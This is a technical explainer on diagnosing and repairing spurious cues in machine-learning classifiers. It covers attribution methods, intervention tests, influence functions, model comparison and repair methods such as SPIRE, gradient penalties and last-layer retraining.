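Cropping out a little of the road would lower model A's score, leave model B's unchanged and raise model C's. SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly on all three models, but an engineer can't determine from their attribution scores which effect cropping would have.

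The general theorem treats this as a test between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "more road raises the score" and "more road lowers it". Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a right answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

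A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no such rule can guarantee more. The theorem has three important conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, with no other information about the data or the training.

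The last condition is the furthest from practice, because training doesn't pick the most misleading model available. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally and in which direction. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests covered single pixels, though, and engineers normally look at whole regions.

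The result also depends on the question asked. Removing the road would lower the score by 1 in all three models, which equals the attribution. When features interact, these two values can also differ, as they did for "not" and "good".

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and an engineer wants to detect a change of more than $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the output when the feature moves by up to $\delta = 0.05$. With $n$ random values of the feature, the chance of detecting it is at least

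$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)^n$$

Five runs give 92%, with no false alarms. Searching ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs for a more than 90% chance of success, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Attribution can still save work by suggesting which few features to test.

### Confirming a cue by changing it

An intervention test needs a control. Suppose an engineer edits a strip of road into 200 photographs of boats on water that the model labelled correctly, and 60 of the labels (30%) change to "car". If a strip of grass of the same size changes 50 of them (25%), only five percentage points are specific to road. The rest probably come from covering the water or from the editing itself.

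The engineer should also remove the road from photographs that the model got wrong, and record both the label and how much the "car" score changed relative to the "boat" score. If the two scores were far apart, even a large change may not flip the label.

Removing one cue at a time can miss a cause. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no effect. The boat on its trailer might behave like this:

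| | Wheels visible | Wheels removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Road visible** | Car | Car |
| **Road removed** | Car | Boat |

An engineer who tested only the road, or only the wheels, would conclude that the factor they tested didn't matter. Testing all four combinations shows that both matter.

#### Edited inputs that look unnatural

A model may change its answer because an edited input is unlike anything in its training data. In Clark and colleagues' study, networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark. They had never learned to associate the watermark with either animal, but it still affected their predictions. The watermark also had the highest attribution of all in these networks.

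In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise shapes, then added a bright pixel to the corner of test images. They treat attribution to the pixel as a mistake because the network had not learned to use it. But a network can respond to a cue it never learned to use, and a high occlusion score for the pixel means that this one did.

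The simplest way to reduce this problem is to try different replacements, such as grass, gravel and sand in place of the road. If all three correct the error, an oddity in one edit probably isn't the reason. The engineer can also make the same edit for a similar model whose training data did not contain the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag, their normal models changed to the marked class in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 85% for the spurious models, so the strangeness of the tag can't explain the higher rate.

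Developers who can retrain the model can also insert one token of a two-token rule into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, as Bastings and colleagues did. That token by itself then no longer marks a text as artificial, so the model has to learn the whole rule.

The most natural test uses new photographs instead of edited ones. The engineer could photograph the same boats on the same trailers, first on asphalt and then on grass, from the same distance and in similar light. This takes much longer than editing a file, so it makes sense to save it for the few cues that have already held up in the quicker tests.

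## Can attributions tell a fault in the data from a fault in the model?

Feature attributions alone usually can't show whether a fault lies in the data or the model. An intervention test can confirm that a classifier treats asphalt as evidence for "car", but the reason might be too few training photographs of boats on land, a training method that favours simple cues, or both. To find out, an engineer has to look at the training examples, train other models on the same data, or check the input and its label.

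### Three places for a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by where they enter the process, two years before the study of hospital tags. Training picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the loss $L$ on the training inputs and labels, and the finished model then processes a new input $x$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta), \qquad \hat{y} = f_{\hat\theta}(x)$$

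A data fault is in the training examples or their labels. A model fault is in the model's design, weights or training, such as when a bug resets some weights or keeps a layer from learning. A test-time fault is in the input $x$, which may be unlike anything in the training data, or which software may have prepared differently, as when the hospital's anaesthesia field went blank.

Data faults and model faults are hard to separate because a spurious cue in the data causes errors only if the model learns to use it. *UNMASK* therefore distinguishes the cues that are associated with a label in the training data from those that the trained model relies on, which may be only some of them.

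Even a single error can have two equally good diagnoses. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, analyse a small regression in which the correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$. Only one training example, $(0, c)$, contains any information about $x_2$, and training includes a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For a new input $(0, t)$, the model predicts

$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

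With $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 3$, the prediction is 2.4 instead of 3. An engineer could blame the data for having only one useful example, or the training for penalising weights too heavily. Using ten copies of the example or cutting the penalty to a tenth would each raise the prediction to 2.93, so the error itself gives no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

### Four planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on them. They measured how alike two maps looked with the structural similarity index:

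| Planted fault | Type | Maps compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background and all dogs on a bamboo forest | Data | The map and a reference mask of the background | Similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Data | Maps of one training image, from networks trained with its right and wrong label | Similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Random weights in the upper layers | Model | Maps before and after the change | Almost no change for several methods |
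| Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | Test-time | Maps from these networks and from one trained on clothing | Often similar to the eye |

The network had clearly learned the background cue, since it classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only a background. The high similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because they come from a relaxed reference mask. The researchers made this mask by weighting the background region by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. The comparison therefore mostly measures whether removing the animal changes the map.

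Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a stricter mask that marks the whole background equally, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One of these two, VarGrad, had the highest score on the relaxed mask (0.98). The researchers also give no scores for a network that ignores the background, and the later study of hospital tags found that maps can highlight a cue that the network ignores.

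**Wrong labels.** The maps hardly depended on whether a training label was right, so looking at them is a poor way to find labelling errors. This is unsurprising because a bird labelled "dog" is still the main object in the picture, and a network that has memorised the wrong label may well use the bird's pixels to recall it. The network also may not have memorised many wrong labels, since it could have reached its training accuracy of 93.2% by matching every correct label and only 32% of the wrong ones. If it still classified the mislabelled bird as "bird", the map should look normal.

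Adebayo and colleagues took a standard ImageNet network and replaced its weights with random values, one layer at a time from the top. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several related methods kept producing nearly the same maps. The researchers connect this to a mathematical result that these methods' rules push the signal towards one fixed pattern as it passes down through the layers, whatever it was at the top. An engineer would notice randomized weights anyway, because accuracy would collapse.

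For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing. Their rank correlation was 0.001, so their pixel rankings were unrelated. An engineer who sees the outline of a shirt in the digit network's map could easily conclude that the network had processed the unfamiliar picture normally.

#### What people noticed

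Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw each classifier's predictions with attribution maps from gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated its readiness for sale on the same 1 to 5 scale as in the later study with 200 people.

The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 with a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 with one that had learned to recognise each dog breed by its background. Participants firmly rejected classifiers with random training labels or a reset top layer, but mostly because they could see without a heat map that the predictions were wrong.

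The background classifier is the more informative case. Its test images had the same backgrounds as its training images, so its predictions were probably mostly right and the maps were the main evidence of a fault. Most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. The task was easier than diagnosis, since participants did not have to say whether the data or the model was at fault.

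### Tracing an error to training examples

Feature attribution examines one input and does not use the training data. Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it influenced a given prediction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines this influence as how the prediction would change if the example were missing or different. Measuring that change directly requires retraining the model once for every example, which is rarely practical.

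Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the score is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The gradient of $L(z)$ describes how the loss on the training example changes with the weights, and the gradient of $L(z')$ does the same for the test loss. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the training example's gradient into a change in the weights. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the test loss after removing $z$. A negative score means that removing the example would reduce the test loss, so the example was harmful.

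Suppose a model predicts the same hospital stay for every patient. It is trained on stays of 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, so it predicts their average, 4. A new patient stays for 2 days, so the loss, half the squared error, is 2. The gradient is 2 for the new patient and −6 for the 10-day example, and $H$ is 1, so the example's score is −12. Dividing by the four training examples gives an estimated change in loss of −3 if the 10-day example is removed. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 2 and a loss of 0, so the true change is −2. The estimate overstates the improvement but correctly identifies the only harmful example.

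The influence score can't show whether the fault is in the data or the model. If the recorded stay of 10 days is a typing error for 1, the data is wrong. If the patient really stayed for ten days, the data is fine and the model is too simple to distinguish between patients. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the record.

Adebayo and colleagues tested influence functions on the faults they had planted and found them promising. For 50 images with a planted background, an average of 91% of the 86 most influential training images also had a planted background. The researchers don't state how common such images were in the training set, so it is unclear how far this exceeds chance. To find wrong labels, they ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. They had to search an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image, compared with about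 50% in a random order. The 11% figure is rough, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points.

#### Which words in which training examples

A list of influential examples can be hard to interpret, especially if each is a long document. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore applied feature attribution to the influence score itself. Their procedure for text is:

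1. Collect a validation set that includes difficult cases.
2. For each case, score the training examples and keep the most and least influential, such as the top and bottom 10%.
3. Compute the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word in those training examples, $\nabla_{x_i} I(z', z_i)$, to find the words behind the influence.
4. Count which words come first most often, or look through the highlighted examples for broader patterns.
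5. Change the suspected artefact in the validation texts and see whether the predictions change.

They tested it on two known artefacts. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which gives away the sentiment. The other artefact comes from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. Models often answer "yes" simply because the two sentences share words. The researchers measured how often a rating was among the top five words, and how often the top word in the training example appeared in both of its sentences:

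| Method | Rating found | Shared word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients on the test input | 64.0% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78.0% | – |
| Influence alone | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Influence with gradients | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Similar training examples with gradients | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similar training examples with integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |

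The combined method is most useful for the sentence pairs. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so even a perfect attribution map of the input could not single out the overlap. In the training examples, some words overlap and others do not, which makes the pattern visible. But the combination that worked best for ratings was only slightly better than influence alone on the sentence pairs, so an engineer who doesn't know the artefact in advance can't know which combination to use.

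The 98% should also be interpreted cautiously, because inverting the rating changed the model's answer in only 34% of the reviews. The method therefore gives stronger evidence that the artefact is in the training data and affects the model than that the artefact determined any particular prediction.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found previously unreported artefacts. In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, replacing "white" with a blank changed 33.3% of the predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the most influential training questions often had the same form as the test question. When they changed "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did.

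In a small trial, nine graduate students tried to identify planted artefacts from a model's errors. They succeeded 47.0% of the time with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential examples alone. The approach's weakness is that it depends on the validation set. If that set contains no boats on land, users will find no errors to trace back to the asphalt in the training photographs.

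Bacha and George extended the idea to images. They replaced the influence function with a simpler score, the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, which avoids inverting $H$. They mapped how much each pixel of a training image affected this score. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They report that the maps also revealed training images that contributed to misclassifications, and a planted patch that ordinary attribution had missed.

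#### How reliable the scores are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that influence scores in deep networks are sensitive to training settings and to the approximation of $H$. It proposes reporting a certified interval for each score instead of a single number, which would at least show when a ranking is too uncertain to use.

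Removing one example is also the wrong way to test for a spurious cue, because thousands of examples may share it. If an engineer deleted one newsgroup message containing "Posting", the model would still learn the same rule from the others. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) estimates the effect of each removal more accurately and adds up the estimates over a whole group.

The most direct recent test is by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They looked for cases where the full model preferred the correct sentence and the reduced model did not, which indicates that the full model had learned from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three versions of influence functions ranked those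 sentences highly.

On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. How often they did varied with the property, model size and method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The top examples for an error could therefore share its subject or phrasing without having caused it.

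*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two tests that researchers use on these methods. One checks whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, and the other checks whether known supporting examples rank first. The retraining test is closer to what an engineer needs before deleting or relabelling data, because a document can support a fact without having taught it to the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on a single type of method may give an incomplete picture of the data's influence.

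Attribution can also be applied to the training process. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides a training run into ten stages and estimates how each one affected the model's use of a spurious cue, such as gender when predicting whether someone has blond hair. The researchers then retrained the model without the most influential stages, and they report that the scores showed where the cue came from. But each stage combines particular training examples with the state of the model at that point, so a harmful stage could reflect a fault in either the data or the model.

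### Does comparing models help?

Another approach is to train different kinds of model on the same data. If a neural network, a linear model and a set of decision trees all rely on asphalt, the cause is probably the data they share. If only the neural network does, its design or training is the more likely cause. This is an inference, and no study seems to have tested it by planting faults in both the data and the model. The lung-scan networks, whose LIME scores barely correlated, are an early sign that models trained on the same data can differ a lot.

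In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared SHAP values on test inputs for which all five models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of their top three features. The figure was 87.6% for comparisons between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

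Two models often use different features when neither has an obvious fault, so the fact that only one of them uses asphalt is weak evidence of a model fault. Inferring a data fault from a cue that both models use is less affected by this problem. In 92.0% of pairs, the two models shared at least one of their top three features, compared with about 40% if each had picked three of 20 features at random. A cue that dominates the data could therefore still appear in most models' top-three lists.

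Agreement between models means more when the models are unlike each other. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. A linear model gives each feature a contribution that does not depend on the other features, while trees can represent interactions such as "road, but only if wheels are visible". Thackshanaramana B argues that more data would not remove this difference if the true relationship contains interactions.

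To rule out random variation, the study compared runs of one tree program with different random seeds and got identical rankings. This is a weak control because the program uses little or no randomness with its default settings. Between two neural networks, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 40% to 49% for pairs of models of different kinds. An engineer should therefore train a network several times before concluding that its design is at fault. The study used inputs on which the models agreed, not inputs they got wrong, so the rankings may differ more or less on errors.

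In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether agreement reflects the data. They generated 81 datasets from known formulas and compared ten models with similar accuracy on each. The more the models' feature rankings agreed, the better the rankings tended to match the formula, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. The correlation was much weaker for whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome (0.33 and 0.22). Agreement between the models' predictions was barely correlated with how well the rankings matched the formula (0.09 and 0.02).

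If several different kinds of model rely heavily on a cue, the cue probably predicts the label in the data, but that doesn't make it spurious. Asphalt and headlights both tend to appear with cars in the training photographs, and only someone who knows the task can say which one the model should use.

Correlated features were the main reason attributions failed to match the formulas, and they can also hide a data fault from this comparison. In a census dataset used to predict income, one tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. But the relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so it also reveals a person's sex. Both models could therefore be using the same pattern through different columns. Wang and colleagues conclude that analysts should use attributions to form hypotheses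 about the data, then test them with other methods.

### From a pattern to a check

A team at Facebook built a system that skips attribution and goes straight to likely causes. Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021), in *AutoNLU*, worked on a voice assistant that turns requests such as "Play my running playlist" into commands. For each error, the program goes through these checks in order and stops at the first one that fits:

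| Check | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written rule conflicts with the label on the error | Rule mismatch | Fix the rule or the label |
| The same request is in the training data with a different label, and the model's confidence is at least 0.9 | Wrong label | Resolve the conflict |
| The request is not in the training data | Too little training data | Generate similar examples |
| None of these | Unknown | Write a new rule for the request |

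Checking the labels before the model is sensible because Sethi and colleagues found labelling errors surprisingly common, including in the labels used to decide that a prediction was wrong. People find failed requests harder to label than ordinary ones, and the labelling instructions were often out of date.

The third check is too crude to diagnose the cause of an error, as the researchers acknowledge. It attributes an error to a lack of data whenever the training set has no exact copy of the request, even if it contains very similar ones. Adding generated examples corrected 65% of a set of errors, but this doesn't prove that a lack of data caused them, since extra examples can also compensate for a weakness in the model. One of the listed errors was "play baby shark", which the model classified as a request for music and the annotators labelled as a request for other media. The program recommended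 more training data, but the user could have wanted either the song or the video.

In that case the categories may be the problem, and neither the training data nor the model necessarily needs repair. The medical abstract about cells turning malignant, which the dataset did not count as a paper about tumours, may be another example. Feature attribution helps here because a map that highlights good evidence for the "wrong" answer is a reason to doubt the label.

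The following table extends the same approach to the patterns that attributions reveal:

| Observed pattern | Candidate fault | Decisive check |
|---|---|---|
| The scores highlight good evidence for the model's answer | Wrong test label | Experts relabel the input without seeing the model's answer or the old label |
| Errors cluster between two classes, and the highlighted evidence fits both | Ill-defined category | Several experts label the same inputs; if they disagree, rewrite the definitions |
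| Errors begin suddenly or come from one source, and a feature is blank or has unusual values | Test-time fault | Process the raw input with the software used in training and run the model again |
| Outputs change for inputs that have not changed | Model fault: damaged or incorrect weights | Compare the weights and outputs with a saved copy of the model |
| The map looks normal, but influential training examples resemble the input and have another label | Data fault: wrong training labels | Experts relabel those examples; retrain with the corrections |
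| A feature unrelated to the task scores highly in many errors | Data fault: a spurious cue that the model uses | Edit the cue, with a control, then retrain on data in which it no longer predicts the label |
| The map highlights sensible features, but no similar training examples exist | Data fault: missing cases | Add such cases and test on new ones; compare with adding the same number of ordinary examples |
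| Other models trained on the same data avoid the error and do not use the cue | Model fault: design or training | Retrain both kinds of model several times on the same data |

The two checks at the top need no retraining, so they should usually be done first. The checks further down still need a person's judgement. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes programs that cluster heat maps to find unusual groups of medical images, such as skin photographs containing a plaster, but someone has to decide whether each group reflects valid or spurious behaviour.

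For the boats on trailers, the labels are clearly right and the photographs are normal, so the engineer would check the training data next. Suppose only 12 of 2,000 training boats are on land, and removing the asphalt corrects most of the errors. The engineer could then train two versions of the same network, one with 200 extra photographs of boats on land and one with 200 of boats on water. If only the first version improves on new photographs of boats on trailers, the shortage of boats on land is enough to explain the errors. If a different network trained on the original data did equally well, the shortage would not be the whole cause.

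## Do the repairs work, and when is it better to change the data or the model?

In controlled tests, some repairs have raised accuracy on the affected examples by tens of percentage points. Gains on ordinary datasets are often much smaller, and accuracy on other examples can fall. Changing the data is usually better when an engineer can get examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If such examples are too hard to get, or the engineer can't access the training data, changing the model makes more sense.

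Researchers usually evaluate repairs by measuring the model's accuracy on separate groups of examples. Examples belong to the same group if they share a class and either all have the cue or all lack it, so cars and boats with and without asphalt form four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, and average group accuracy is the mean across groups, with rare groups counting as much as common ones.

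### Changing the data

An engineer can correct labels, delete or edit existing examples, or collect new ones. Correcting labels is the natural repair when they are wrong, but it can't help if the training set has too few boats on land.

Deleting examples can break the link between a cue and a label, but it wastes data. If a training set has 800 photographs and the rarest of its four groups has 8, cutting every group to 8 leaves only 32 photographs. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) cites earlier work in which subsampling and reweighting did less well than adding examples or changing the training objective. Collecting more photographs of the rarest group avoids the waste but takes time. Editing existing photographs is a quicker substitute.

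#### Adding and removing objects

Plumb and colleagues built a system called SPIRE that edits photographs in this way. Their main example is a model that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a public collection of photographs with the objects outlined by hand. Most of the rackets appear with a person. The model detected 86.6% of the rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when no person was.

The procedure is:

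1. Hide the people in photographs that contain both a racket and a person, and count how often the model's answer changes. It changed 63% of the time.
2. Do the same for other pairs of objects, rank the results, and have a person decide which patterns are spurious.
3. Sort the training photographs into four groups: both objects, only a racket, only a person, and neither.
4. Make edited copies, with objects added or removed, until the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket.
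5. Retrain on the original photographs and the edited copies.
6. Measure accuracy in each group, using only unedited photographs.

SPIRE starts with an intervention test and doesn't need attribution maps. Plumb and colleagues show one photograph whose saliency map suggests that the model ignored the person, but the model failed to detect the racket once they removed that person.

The fourth step has to avoid creating a new cue. If the engineer only covered people in photographs of rackets, the grey boxes would always appear with a racket, and the model could learn to use the boxes instead. SPIRE therefore edits photographs in several directions. Let $p$ be the share of photographs with a person that also contain a racket. When half of all photographs contain a racket, half contain a person and $p$ is above 0.5, the program copies photographs from each large group into each small one with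 probability

$$\frac{2p - 1}{2p}$$

With 200 photographs and $p = 0.9$, this probability is 0.44, which gives:

| Group | Original | Edited copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Half of the edited copies contain a racket, so signs of editing don't predict the label.

Rackets are much rarer than this in COCO, and full balance would require a huge number of edited copies. SPIRE instead removes the person from $\delta$ copies of photographs with both objects and the racket from another $\delta$, where

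$$\frac{B}{B + P + \delta} = \frac{R + \delta}{R + N + \delta}$$

Here $B$, $R$, $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of photographs with both a racket and a person, only a racket, only a person, and neither. The equation sets $\delta$ so that rackets are equally common in photographs with and without people. In an invented dataset with $B = 95$, $R = 5$, $P = 1{,}000$ and $N = 900$, it gives $\delta \approx 75$, so 150 edited copies are enough.

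Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. They repaired all 29 together. They also repaired a model that distinguished runways from streets by looking for aeroplanes. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model ranks photographs of the right class above the others:

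| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, balanced for each of the 29 patterns | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| COCO, original mix | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| UnRel, photographs of objects in unusual settings | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense, another set of unusual scenes | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Runway or street, balanced for aeroplanes | 48.9 | 83.2 |
| Runway or street, original mix | 95.0 | 92.8 |

The runway repair clearly succeeded, though it lowered performance on the original mix by about two points. The improvement across the 29 COCO patterns was small. On average, the gap between how well the model detected an object with and without its usual companion shrank by 14.2%.

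A separate benchmark may help explain the difference. The researchers built training sets for 13 pairs of objects and varied the strength of the correlation. The model showed little sign of relying on the cue in five pairs, even when the correlation was almost perfect. For the other eight, SPIRE produced the most accurate models when the correlation was strong, but no method made much difference when it was weak.

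SPIRE normally requires outlines of both objects, which most datasets don't have. In the COCO repair, Plumb and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer after finding that this worked better, so the repair wasn't purely a change to the data.

#### Editing the training examples behind an error

Text allows smaller edits. Meng, Fan and colleagues (*Pair the Dots*, 2020) traced errors to particular words in particular training examples and then changed those words. For example, a classifier mistook "best" for praise in a film review that began "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". The training reviews most responsible for this error included one that used "best" as real praise, "another best of the year selection".

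The researchers started with errors in the development set, the labelled examples that developers use while building a model. For each error, they used gradients to find the word that had pushed the model towards the wrong label, and influence functions to find the training examples that had made this word important. They replaced words in those examples with synonyms or antonyms, chosen to shift the attribution towards the right words, then added the edited copies to the training set and retrained the model.

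Accuracy on a separate test set rose by at most about one percentage point. The original model had scored 93.2% on film reviews and 94.4% on news topics. When Meng and colleagues added more edited examples per error, the model overfitted the development set and test accuracy dropped sharply. They report that four examples per error worked best, but they also say that accuracy rose with up to eight.

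One likely weakness is that an edited copy keeps its label even if an antonym reverses its meaning. The overfitting also shows that engineers need to test a repair on different errors from the ones they used to design it.

The same technique was much better at damaging a model than at repairing one. Editing one training example per test review cut accuracy on film reviews from 93.2% to 68.1%. The comparison is uneven because the damaging edits targeted the test reviews directly, while a repair has to work on unseen reviews.

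### Changing the model

#### Penalising attributions

If an engineer knows which parts of the input shouldn't matter, training can penalise the model for using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on gradients to the ordinary loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

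The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if somebody has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so this term penalises large gradients on marked features. The third is a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added a grey square to a corner of each image, and in the training images its shade revealed the digit. An ordinary network was 55% accurate on test images with random shades. After the researchers marked the squares in the training data, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

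This is close to a complete repair, but the researchers knew exactly where the cue was. In a simpler test with small coloured images, marking only 50 examples was enough to change the rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder because the usual validation set contains the same cue, so a model scores better by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms about equal in size.

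*Interpretations are useful* (2019) replaces the gradient with an attribution method called contextual decomposition, so it can penalise interactions between features as well as single features. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes the general form as a prediction loss plus an explanation error, where the user supplies the explanation the model should have.

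Plumb and colleagues benchmarked five earlier methods, including both penalties. Most helped when the cue nearly always appeared with the object. Only feature splitting also helped, mildly, when the cue indicated that the object was absent, as when a model learns that a photograph of a cat won't contain a tie.

A gradient penalty can also change the explanation without changing the model's behaviour. Let $c$ be 1 if an X-ray has a hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the tag affects the raw score through

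$$s(c) = 4\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 0.25) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - 0.75)\big]$$

The slope is zero at both 0 and 1, the only values in the data, so the penalty is zero too. But adding the tag raises the score by 2, which moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.88. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $c = 0$ would reveal this dependence by giving the tag an attribution of 2.

Training doesn't have to find such a solution, and it evidently didn't in the digit experiment, since accuracy recovered on images with random squares. But a clean gradient map is weak evidence that a gradient penalty worked, because training optimised that map directly. The engineer still has to change the cue and see whether the predictions change.

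#### Disabling learned features

Engineers can also turn off the internal features that respond to the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites FIND, a system for debugging text classifiers by Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), as an example of this approach. This repair turns the features off for every input, whereas Wong and colleagues set single features to zero for one image at a time. The engineer has to know which features respond to the cue, and the model loses useful evidence if a feature for asphalt also responds to grey hulls.

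A related method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), removes a direction in the model's internal activity. If $a$ is the activity at some layer, $v$ a vector of length one that points in the direction of the cue, and $z$ the average activity for examples without the cue, the method replaces $a$ with

$$a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

Later layers then receive the same amount of the cue for every input. To find $v$, the engineer needs examples of one class with and without the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested P-ClArC on nine image datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. With correct group labels, P-ClArC raised average group accuracy on all nine, by 0.9 to 27.5 percentage points.

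#### Correcting attention maps

Marking irrelevant regions by hand is slow. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) built DeepFuse to speed it up, and describe it in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The tool gathers images in which the model's attention overlaps with objects that shouldn't matter, such as a snowboard in a photograph that the model classifies by gender. It then suggests a better boundary for the model's attention, which the engineer confirms. Finally, it retrains the model to reduce both its prediction errors and the mismatch between its attention and the confirmed boundary.

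Twelve experienced engineers used DeepFuse over two days to revise a gender classifier. All twelve produced classifiers with higher accuracy and better attention than existing techniques did. The accuracy gain is more informative, because the training optimises attention directly. The most direct test of the repair would be accuracy on women with snowboards and men without them.

#### Retraining the last layer

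Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set in which all groups are the same size, without using an explanation. It assumes that the network has learned to recognise both boats and asphalt, and that the last layer merely gives asphalt too much weight. Only the small set needs group labels, and it should consist of examples that weren't used in the original training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes a held-out set with better group balance as an attractive option when group labels are expensive.

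### Repairs with and without explanations

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. The cues included a watermark on photographs of smiling people, gender in a hair-colour task, and the colour of tissue samples from two hospitals. Except in one dataset, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups had only eight training and two validation images. They tested DFR and P-ClArC along with three other methods:

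- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to groups with a high loss.
- RR-ClArC penalises the model's sensitivity to the cue's direction in its internal activity.
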